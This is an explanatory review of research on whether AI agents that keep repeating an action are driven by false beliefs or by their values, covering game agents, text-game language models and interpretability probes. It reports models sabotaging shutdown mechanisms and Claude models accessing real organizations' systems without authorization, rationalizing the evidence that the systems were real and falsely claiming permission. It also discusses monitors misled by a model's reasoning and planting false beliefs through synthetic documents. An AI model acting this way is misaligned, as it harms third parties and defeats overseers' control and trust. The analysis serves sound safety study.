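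In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and opens chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had.

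In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and enemies. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, on 100,000 levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues describe the first agent as having learned the goal of collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, and the second as having learned the goal of moving right. They acknowledge that other goals might also explain the behavior.

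### Reading the same games as false beliefs

The key collector may have wanted only to open chests and expected to need every key. It did need every key during training, when chests always outnumbered keys. In the test, once the agent had a key for every chest, picking up another did not help it open any more chests.

Extra keys would be worth collecting even if an agent saw only a slight chance of using them to open more chests. The agents' discount factor was 0.999, so a 20-step detour reduces the value of a waiting chest by about 2 percent. If one chest is left, an agent should fetch a spare key first if it sees more than about a 2 percent chance that the key will open another chest. The agents also chased the keys on the display, but an agent might do this either because it valued keys or because it wanted them for chests and mistook the pictures for keys it could pick up.

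The CoinRun agent may have expected its reward at the end of the level. It had always found its reward there, and nothing in its training indicated that the coin mattered and the end didn't. Three of the control experiments are relevant to this explanation.

Langosco and colleagues examined the *critic*, a part of the system that learns to predict future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. They compared its predictions on 950 images, with and without a coin. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This looks like a false belief about where reward comes from.

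When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic predicted the most reward just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. This is evidence against the agent having a goal of reaching the wall or believing that the reward is there. The behavior is consistent with a goal of moving right, a belief that the reward is as far right as possible, or a habit of running right.

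In the remaining control, the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, and the agents became much better at going to it. Those levels could have corrected a belief about where reward comes from or given the agent a different goal. Training changes the whole network, so the improvement doesn't show which happened.

A longer test would not have shown whether the agent valued running right or believed it still worked. The network had no memory and saw only the current picture, and the researchers did not train it further during the test. It could reach the end of a thousand levels without a reward and still run right in the next one. It had no way to revise a belief, so its persistence is not evidence of how firmly it held one.

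Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for goal misgeneralization. It compares how well the agent's path can be predicted by assuming that the agent pursues some reward or that it follows a fixed rule without pursuing anything. They tried the test on paths they constructed in a small grid. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a path that led to the goal's former location, and 0.07 to a path that wandered at random after the starting point was moved.

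An agent that wants to reach the goal but believes the goal is still in its old location would take the same path as an agent that wants to reach the old location. The test can't distinguish them because the goal-directed explanations it compares differ only in what the agent wants, not in what the agent believes. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works. By that standard, a false belief about the goal's location is a gap in the agent's capabilities, and the agent may still have the right goal.

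A later example has the same ambiguity. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a discussion of which goals training tends to produce, describes an agent that scores by collecting apples in a grid and needs shields against monsters. The agent trained in short games with five monsters. In a longer game, it destroyed them all but kept collecting shields. The discussion lists several goals that would have worked about equally well in training, such as "collect shields and apples" and "collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples", and suggests that training favors the simpler goal. But the agent had hardly ever been without monsters, so it may also have expected more to come.

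An experimenter could test this by first teaching the agent, in games without shields, that a blue border means no more monsters will appear. If the agent still collected shields inside a blue border, it would be harder to attribute this to an expectation of more monsters. The experimenter would still need evidence that the agent applied what it had learned about the border to games with shields.

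### Tools that stop working

A *language model* is a program trained to predict text. Unlike the game-playing agents, it can respond to failure without further training, because its input can include a record of what it has tried. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) used this ability in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* to build a close counterpart of the broken lever. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games they generated themselves, so they knew exactly what evidence the models were trained on.

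In one game, a key opens a locked chest 80 percent of the time. In 5 percent of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. A failed key looks the same either way. After k failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ).

Switching to the hammer is the better choice once the probability that the lock has changed passes about 0.44, which happens after two failures. The players in the training games switched with a probability exactly equal to the probability that the lock had changed. The researchers measured how the models divided their probability between the key and the hammer after training on these games, and again after reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for getting out of the room.

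| Failures in a row | Probability that the lock has changed | Share on the hammer before reinforcement learning | Share on the hammer afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models' choices matched the probabilities almost exactly. Afterward, they no longer matched because they were closer to the best decision. A model that still put the chance of a changed lock at 21 percent would have good reason to try the key again, so taking the 10 percent as its belief would wrongly suggest that it had become more confident in the key.

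Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then made switching after two failures rare in the training games by adding players who kept using the key until it had failed four times. When such switches made up at most 1 in 232 decisions, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs taught the model to switch. Reinforcement learning even made switching rarer, because it rewarded using the key when the key worked and had almost no successful switches to reward.

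Suppose an observer explains this persistence by belief alone and assumes that the model's choices match its beliefs. If the model switches after two failures once in 232 times, the observer must conclude that it thinks locks change about once in 5,800 games, when they actually changed once in 20. The model could have persisted without this belief or any liking for the key, because most of the players it imitated had kept using the key for too long.

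The amount of training also mattered. The algorithm had the model attempt each problem several times and compared the results, so the model could learn to switch from a group of attempts only if it switched and won in at least one of them. The model had even odds of learning to switch in a run expected to contain about 35 such groups. With the switch at 1 in 232, the original amount of training provided too few, but when the researchers trained for four or eight times as long, the model learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs. Two models could therefore persist to different degrees because one had trained longer, and an observer could not tell this from their behavior alone.

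### Few direct tests

Researchers seem to have run few other tests in which an AI agent's action stops working, its outcome becomes worthless, or the outcome arrives without the action. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model meant to imitate people in psychology experiments, on a choice between two slot machines. For 50 trials the first machine paid 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, and then the rates swapped. In some runs, Centaur showed no sign of having learned about the swap. The paper also found that a model that only predicts repetition can predict choices in this task reasonably well, so good predictions don't show that a model learns from reward as people do.

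*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) had language models build a tower of 15 blocks that fell down when it reached a certain height. The models could give up or try again, and the paper treats trying again as a natural sign of goal-directedness. In another task, the models could measure a block's height as many times as they liked, with less to gain from each further measurement. The paper warns that a language model can get stuck repeating its own output, so the number of measurements doesn't distinguish habitual from deliberate behavior. Giving up is ambiguous too, because an agent may fail for lack of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to control for this by testing capabilities first.

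Other researchers have asked language models for their judgments directly. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) described 20 to 100 trials in words, always with zero contingency, and asked models to respond on a scale from 0 to 100. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning? Insights from Contingency Judgment* (2025) uses the same kind of task. Such a judgment could reveal a false belief about a contingency, but the task doesn't require the model to act on that belief. Vaghi and colleagues had people press for an outcome and then asked for their judgments. Doing both with the same model would show whether its actions match what it reports.

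Unlike a rat, a language model may have been trained on descriptions of this kind of experiment, so a model that keeps pressing a lever that no longer works may be doing what the literature says a rat does. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out this explanation.

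Schulz and Scheuber propose asking models from other developers to predict an experiment's result. They tested this on an experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about a traumatic event and fell after it read a relaxation text. Three other models predicted the direction and size of both changes for a person reading the same texts, so the experiment can't distinguish an anxious state from a likely continuation of the text. Results should be harder to predict when the agent's behavior depends on the consequences of its own actions and nothing in the text describes the expected response. The key-and-hammer models avoid the problem because they were trained only on the games.

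### Models that interfered with shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. The models were working through a series of math problems when they received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working on the problems.

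Such a model might want to stay on for its own sake, or only to finish the problems. Google DeepMind researchers tried to separate these explanations in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about a shutdown | 7% |
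| The model must allow a shutdown if one is announced | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown also means that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The first figure, 93 percent, includes more than sabotage of the shutdown. Google DeepMind counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including trying to submit the answers early. The researchers found that in runs where the model had been told to allow a shutdown but didn't comply, it always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress in its written reasoning.

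The last condition works much like outcome devaluation. Once the model has submitted its answers, staying on no longer helps with the task, so a model that valued staying on more than obeying should still resist. There was no resistance in 1,000 runs, or in 500 runs each of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In the lever model's terms, the value of staying on (w) was less than the weight the AI gave to the instruction (c), but w could still have been more than zero. Google DeepMind accepts that its results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

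The clarified instructions are harder to interpret because they gave more weight to allowing the shutdown and also made finishing the math problems less valuable, by telling the model not to worry about them. They may also have corrected a false belief about what the user wanted. Before the clarification, the model sometimes considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Among the runs in which it failed to comply, it did this in 33 percent of those without advance warning and in 89 percent of the smaller number with a warning.

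A commenter on Google DeepMind's post disagreed that ambiguous instructions explained why the model avoided shutdown. The commenter argued that the model recognized that avoiding shutdown would help it achieve its goal, and that clearer instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. Developers, the commenter added, couldn't write an instruction against every harmful action that might be useful to a model. Another commenter distinguished avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and argued that the experiment gave no evidence of the general tendency. Both treated staying on as a means to something else, but they disagreed about how worrying that is.

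Clear instructions don't work for every model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's results from more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some of which interfered with shutdown up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Google DeepMind had also found Palisade's clarified instructions less effective than its own. A rate of 97 percent shows that the instruction had little influence on those models, but it doesn't show that they valued staying on, because they still had a task to finish. Giving the same models the shutdown message after they had finished would be more informative.

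### Models that acted on real systems

In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and attributed them mainly to the models' mistaken belief that the targets were part of a simulation. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* revised that judgment. Anthropic now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about possible harm.

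Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. The investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of output the original had received, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the original had clearly recognized such signs in only 1 percent of its actions.

Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the instructions gave the original model grounds to expect a simulation and the copies had not seen them. Suppose the original model started out 99 percent sure that the system was simulated, and each piece of evidence was four times as likely if the system was real. The probability that the system was real should then rise to only 4 percent after one piece of evidence, but to 91 percent after five, and the model took more than 1,800 actions. The pieces of evidence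 were not independent, since a good enough simulation would produce all of them, but it is hard to see how a strong prior could justify so little doubt for so long.

The investigators also edited the evidence and reran the model from just before it committed to a harmful plan. When they added signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. The model abandoned its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22 percent of reruns.

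A false belief doesn't fully explain the behavior, but beliefs still affected it. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to finishing the exercise and −H to harming a real system. If p is the probability that the system is real, the agent goes ahead as long as p × H is less than 1. An agent that goes ahead when p is 0.5 and stops when p is close to 1 has an H between 1 and 2, so it treats serious harm to strangers as at most twice as important as finishing an exercise. The experiment doesn't measure p for Mythos 5, because 88 percent is how often it mentioned the possibility, not how likely it thought it was.

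Momentum may also have contributed. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 percent of the time if it came right before the next action, but only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier. This resembles the habit model of Miller and colleagues, in which doing something makes an agent more likely to do it again.

The other two models that Anthropic studied closely did similar things for apparently different reasons. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognized a real company and stopped. When the investigators reran it from that point, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5 percent of the time. It always stopped if they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the environment was real, and never stopped if the sentence said that the environment was simulated. When the investigators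 offered the model an approved way to abandon the task soon after its original target had disappeared, it took the offer every time. This suggests it didn't value the attack for its own sake.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real barely changed the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the company's system, which went from 69 to 67 percent. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23 percent, and a prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. The model's belief about permission therefore seems to have mattered more than its belief about whether the company was real. But a notice that forbids access can be a command as well as information, so some of the drop may reflect obedience.

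The assessment also makes it harder to tell belief from value, because an agent's wish to continue can sustain its false belief. When the investigators gave the research model only unmistakable evidence that its environment was real, it left those targets alone in every rerun, but it then always looked for other targets that might be simulated. Correcting such a belief may not stop the behavior for long if the agent still wants a reason to continue.

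Anthropic later tested its models on a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, it is hard to tell whether they would have stopped in a real one.

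### Stated reasons as evidence

Experimenters can ask a language model why it acts, and many models write out their reasoning before each action. What they write is often informative. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) had models manage simulated investments under competing goals, such as maximizing profits and minimizing emissions. The goals the models stated at the end of the simulation generally matched their behavior.

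A match between a model's stated goal and its actions is weaker evidence about what caused those actions than it seems. The model can read the record of what it did and describe a goal that fits, much as a person might infer from pressing a pedal that they expected a shock. Even if a model accurately reports that it is trying to make profits, that report doesn't establish whether it wants them for their own sake.

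The answers in Anthropic's assessment also changed with the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 percent of its answers, but in 27 percent when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When they asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 percent of the time. In 75 percent of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it was authorized, but when the investigators asked who had authorized it, it conceded every time that it wasn't.

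A model can also report good values and still carry on. When the investigators asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it continued with the task anyway, usually because it maintained that the target was simulated. If its answers were sincere, a false belief explains its persistence. But the model may have adopted that belief in order to continue, in which case its answers are weak evidence of what it would do once it knew the truth.

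Written reasoning can mislead other observers. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 50 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 percent when it could, because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But it warns that models don't always write down everything they are thinking, and weak evidence from inside Mythos 5's network suggested that it had doubts it didn't express. A stated reason is most useful when it suggests an experiment. After reading that Gemini was trying to finish its task, Google DeepMind changed the instructions and the timing of the shutdown to test that explanation. Anthropic likewise tested Opus 4.7's claim to have permission.

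### How a small error can turn a means into an end

In their example with the common state, the stepping stone and the goal, Marklund and colleagues prove how small an error in the reward function is enough to keep an agent on the stepping stone. They describe a learned reward function that mixes the true reward with the value of each state, meaning how good the agent's prospects are from there:

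learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

The learned reward is correct when β is 0 and counts every useful means as an end when β is 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above 0, the agent will stay on the stepping stone forever if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait after the goal is long enough.

Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1,000, the stepping stone gives −1, and the agent waits an average of 100 steps in the common state between attempts. An agent that keeps returning to the goal earns about 9.8 per step. Because the stepping stone leads straight to the goal, its value is about 979 higher than that of the common state. With β = 0.01, the learned reward for the stepping stone is 8.8, while going on to the goal earns about 9.9 learned reward per step, so the agent goes on. With β = 0.02, the stepping stone's learned reward rises to 18.6, while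 going on to the goal earns only about 10. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone, and its true reward falls from 9.8 to −1 per step.

The change is so abrupt because the agent can collect the stepping stone's reward at every step but the goal's reward only about once every 102 steps. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever an agent can't often revisit high-reward states but can often revisit useful states that give little reward themselves.

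This agent has no false beliefs and knows that moving on would take it to the goal. An agent with the correct rewards could behave the same way if it confused the two actions and thought "stay" led to the goal. If that agent could learn, it would discover its mistake after one step, whereas no amount of experience would change the behavior of the agent with the wrong reward.

An agent trained on a learned reward function behaved similarly in an experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder to fetch a key, and the game ends when the player completes the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to the learned reward, which was high when the agent moved up the ladder. Researchers could examine that reward and didn't have to infer it from the climbing.

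Marklund and colleagues also describe how the same error could make an AI system resist shutdown. Suppose people want the system to shut itself down, and a learned reward function gives it some credit for each step toward doing so. The system could then earn more by repeating those steps than by finishing, since it can earn nothing once it is off. It would appear to be trying to shut down while deliberately avoiding the final step.

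## What evidence from inside the agent would have to show

Marklund and colleagues could read their agent's reward function, so they could explain why it stayed on the stepping stone. Most trained agents have no separate reward function to read. They are neural networks, which compute an output from an input through many layers of arithmetic. Anything such an agent believes or wants has to be somewhere in the network, and researchers usually look for it in the *activations*, the numbers that pass between the layers.

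*Interpretability* is the study of what goes on inside a network, including what its activations represent and how the network uses them. Two of its basic tools are *probes* and *edits*. A probe is a small program that learns to read a piece of information from the activations, such as whether a lever works. An edit changes the activations while the network runs, so researchers can see what it does differently.

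### What researchers would have to find

To learn why an agent keeps pressing a dead lever, researchers would need:

- a variable inside the network that follows the contingency when the experimenter varies it
- a separate variable that follows the worth of the press itself
- evidence that each variable affects what the agent does
- edits that change one variable and leave the other alone

The variables inside a brain or a network aren't labeled, but an experimenter can label one by relating it to something they control. If an activation is high whenever a lever has been working and low whenever it hasn't, that is a reason to interpret the activation as a belief about the lever.

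The experimenter has to lower the contingency as well as raise it. An agent may come to enjoy pressing levers that have fed it well, so its enjoyment could rise with the contingency, as could its belief that pressing works. After a lever breaks and the agent has had plenty of time to notice, the belief should weaken, but the acquired liking might remain.

It is harder to vary how much the agent values pressing the lever for its own sake. If the agent is a program, the experimenter can reward the press itself on some levers but not others, whether or not a pellet follows, and compare the program's activations. Even then, the program might represent this reward as one more outcome it expects from pressing.

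A probe has to detect what the agent believes about the lever, even when that belief is false. Researchers can train the probe on levers that the agent knows well and then use it after a lever breaks. This assumes that the agent's network represents false beliefs in the same way as true ones.

Given such variables, the lever model predicts that setting the believed contingency D to 0 would stop the believer, because a press would then be worth nothing to it. The valuer would keep pressing, because it would still get 2 from a press that costs 1. Setting the intrinsic value w to 0 would stop only the valuer. The table gives the highest cost at which each of several agents would still press.

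| Agent | Before any edit | After setting D to 0 | After setting w to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer (w = 0, D = 0.5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Valuer (w = 2, D = 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed agent (w = 2, D = 0.3) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Agent with two weak reasons (w = 0.6, D = 0.06) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Agent that expects water worth 10 with probability 0.5 (w = 0, D = 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An experimenter who made only one edit and checked only whether the agent pressed at a cost of 1 could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The agent with two weak reasons stops after either edit, so it would look like a believer to someone who edited D and like a valuer to someone who edited w. The mixed agent keeps pressing after either edit. Measuring the highest cost at which the agent will press shows how much each reason contributes.

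Neither edit affects the agent that expects water, so the experimenter has reason to look for another cause. A habit that depended on neither variable would give the same result. To rule out all such causes, researchers would need a set of variables that fully determines the network's output, which *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) calls *causally complete*. The paper considers such a set unlikely for ChatGPT but perhaps possible for networks trained on artificial tasks, such as a kind of addition.

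### How the ambiguity can return inside a network

A network may store only the total value of each action. In the lever model, a press has a total value of 5 both to a believer with D = 0.5 and to a valuer with w = 5, and an agent needs only that total to decide whether to press. If training leaves only the total, the two agents are alike internally as well as in behavior. Setting the total to 0 stops both from pressing, and neither contains a separate belief.

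Some language models seem to contain a total of this kind. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probes worked about as well using fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in a layer. Switching off the most important 1 percent in any one of four layers cut a model's score on math problems from 75.2 percent to between 1.2 and 37 percent, depending on the layer. Switching off random neurons made little difference.

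Xu and colleagues use the term *value neurons* for neurons that track the model's expected success. But a model could predict its own success without wanting it, so expected success doesn't separate what the model thinks will happen from how much it wants that to happen. They also describe the evidence from switching off neurons as preliminary, partly because the neurons they chose may overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

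A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network carries a trace of recent failures, and a probe reads from it that the lever no longer works. If the trace doesn't affect the network's behavior, the agent may still be pressing because of an outdated expectation stored elsewhere. A researcher who trusted the probe could wrongly conclude that the agent knew the lever didn't work and pressed it because it liked to.

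An edit may change both variables. Suppose that lowering the food the agent expects from a press by 1 also lowers the intrinsic value of the press by 0.4, because the network stores the two in overlapping sets of activations. The mixed agent expects food worth 3 and values the press itself at 2. Removing the expected food lowers the intrinsic value to 0.8, so the agent stops. If the edit had changed only the expected food, the agent would have kept pressing because it values the press itself.

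The size of an edit matters too. Many researchers use *steering*, which adds or subtracts a fixed pattern in the activations instead of setting a variable to a chosen value. Subtracting 0.5 from D brings the believer to 0, as intended. But it takes the valuer from 0 to −0.5, which amounts to a belief that pressing prevents food. If the valuer also likes food, a press is then worth 2 − 5 = −3, so the valuer stops as well.

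Beliefs and desires may also share parts of a network. In an experiment from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a language model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue and answers "blue" when asked what she thinks. The researchers copy in a small slice of the activations from a similar item about red to see whether the answer becomes "red". The paper concludes that the model uses the same slot for the color whether the question is about Anna's belief or about reality. A network might similarly use one slot for "pellet" as both the outcome it expects and the outcome it wants, so an edit to that slot would change both.

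The paper also warns that an edit can have the intended effect without touching the mechanism the model normally uses. Its method searches for the slice that best changes the answer, and a flexible enough search may find one that the model doesn't rely on.

### When an internal variable counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements that a representation in a large language model (LLM) should meet to count as a belief:

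- **Accuracy.** On questions where the model should know the answer, the beliefs that researchers decode should mostly be true.
- **Coherence.** The beliefs should roughly obey logic and probability, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change them.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of decoding should work across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model should use the representation as a belief when it works out what to say.

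For an agent that presses levers to get pellets, the probability of a pellet decoded from its internal representation should be high for levers that work, and the decoded probabilities of getting a pellet and of getting none should add up to 1. The same probe should work for buttons and chains, and changing the representation should change how the agent acts. A representation can meet each of these requirements to a greater or lesser degree.

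A probe's accuracy alone does not show what it detects. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein reexamined probes that other researchers had trained to recognize true statements. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy dropped from more than 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once the set included negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently detected some property that correlated with truth in the original statements. A lever probe could similarly detect how recently the agent ate.

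Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because they treat true beliefs as a starting point. Once researchers have a method that reliably finds true beliefs, they can use it to look for false ones. Asking whether a belief is reasonable given the evidence would be closer to Lewis's test of eligible interpretations, but Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy because truth is usually easier to check. In the lever case, though, the experimenter controls the evidence, so researchers could compare a probe's reading with the probability that a believer with a given prior should have reached.

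The use requirement brings back part of the original problem. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help a model that is trying to deceive as much as one that is trying to tell the truth, but the two will behave differently. To predict how changing a belief should affect behavior, researchers need some idea of the model's goals. For example, lowering D has no effect on the valuer's pressing, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that D isn't a belief. Testing D in another task, such as the nose-poke bets for water, would help avoid this mistake.

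Sometimes the agent has neither a separate belief nor a separate value. This would be true if its pressing depended on a single total, or on a direct link from what it sees to what it does, and no part of the network represented what pressing leads to separately from what pressing is worth. The CoinRun agent could be like this, since nothing in its behavior requires it to represent what running right leads to.

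An observer could still describe such an agent in terms of beliefs and desires. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that one may be able to assign a model of the world and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, though it needn't have learned either. Herrmann and Levinstein think if nothing in a model meets their standard, it probably isn't useful to say the model has beliefs. A developer would then have to retrain the behavior itself, because there would be no belief or value to change.

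A probe may miss the two variables even when they are present, because a network may spread them over many activations or store them in a form that the probe can't read. We also have some reason to expect capable agents to have something like beliefs. *General agents contain world models* proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, in the sense that its policy determines the transition probabilities. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that a closely related theorem leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents a world model internally.

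### Goals and plans in game-playing networks

An early attempt to find a goal inside a network used a maze-solver that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese always in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used a few distances in the maze to predict its choice correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes. Always guessing the cheese would have been correct in 71.4 percent.

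About halfway through the network are 128 *channels*, each a grid of activations that corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activations were high at the location of the cheese. They replaced these activations with ones from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred move changed at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, it changed 40 percent of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11 percent when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 activations often sent the network toward the corresponding part of the maze.

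Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the edited network might go to the marked spot either because it now takes the cheese to be there or because the edit has made the spot itself attractive. The first explanation fits better, since the channels track the cheese's location and the edited network tends to act as if the cheese had moved. The channels therefore look like a belief that drives behavior, though the belief is about where the cheese is, not about what an action brings about.

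The edits don't isolate a second variable for how much the network values cheese, and they don't explain why it keeps going to the corner. They also affected only part of the mechanism, since moving the cheese redirected the network more reliably than editing all 11 channels did.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The researchers used probes on each square's activations to predict whether and from which direction the agent would later step onto that square, and which way it would push a box off it. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

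The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network so that it planned to avoid the short route and start along the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent solved 90 to 99 percent of these levels by the long route. With edits of similar strength based on untrained probes, it did so in only about 30 percent. Edits to plans for pushing boxes worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent for untrained probes.

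*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of a Sokoban network, altered the network's permanent weights. In one very large level, the original network's plan faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the agent failed. After the change, the plan reached farther and the agent solved the level.

The evidence that these plans drive behavior is strong, but a plan depends on both beliefs and wants. An agent might plan to avoid the short route because it dislikes that route or thinks it is blocked. Still, plans could help explain persistence. If an agent that collects useless keys planned to get the next key and then go to a chest, it would seem to want the key for the chest. If its plan always ended at the key, that would suggest it wanted the key itself, unless it couldn't plan any further ahead. An agent that collected keys without any plan might be acting from habit.

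### Beliefs inside language models

Some of the clearest evidence of internal beliefs comes from networks that predict sequences. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on symbols from a *hidden Markov model*. Such a model moves between hidden states and produces a symbol at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. For one process, these probabilities form a fractal pattern when plotted, and a linear probe found nearly the same pattern in the network's activations.

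A lever that may break is a process of this kind, with the hidden states "working" and "broken". A similar probe could show whether each failure lowers the probability a network assigns to its lever still working, as it does for the breakage-aware agent.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended this to six ordinary language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of which they invented for the study. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the ideal probabilities with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit was extremely low when they shuffled the probabilities or replaced them with random ones.

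The researchers also replaced a model's internal belief with one that fit a different sequence. The model's predictions moved toward what the new belief implied, whereas inserting random beliefs had no such effect. In the early layers of some models, the network seemed to restore the original belief. An experimenter would have to check for this in a lever-pressing agent, because one that kept pressing after a belief edit might have restored its original belief.

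These experiments found a variable that changes with the evidence and affects what the model does. Balcells and colleagues caution that the belief includes the probabilities of the next symbol, which may account for the whole effect on the model's output. Researchers also have no separate variable for value to look for in this task, because nothing in it is worth more to the model than anything else.

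Related work suggests that networks can represent different quantities separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports this for different parts of what a transformer predicts. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that each agent's beliefs could be decoded separately from transformers trained on exchanges between two interacting agents. These results give some hope of finding a belief and a value stored separately, although both quantities in the second study are beliefs.

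Researchers can also change a belief by training a language model on synthetic documents that present a falsehood as fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) measures how deeply a model believes the falsehood by testing whether the model applies it to related questions, defends it when challenged and represents it internally like things it already knew. This training often succeeds, but beliefs that contradict basic knowledge of the world are fragile.

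When the researchers asked the original model about the documents, it rated many of them as clearly synthetic, but training on the documents still changed its beliefs. This method may therefore work on an agent that would doubt a message telling it that its lever no longer works.

Such training alters the whole network, so it may change more than the targeted belief. Documents saying that the lever no longer works might also convey that pressing it is foolish, and so make pressing less attractive to the model. Researchers could check for this by training a second model to value pressing for its own sake, then training it on the same documents. If that model also stopped pressing, the documents would have changed more than its belief about the lever.

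### Changing whether a model thinks it is being tested

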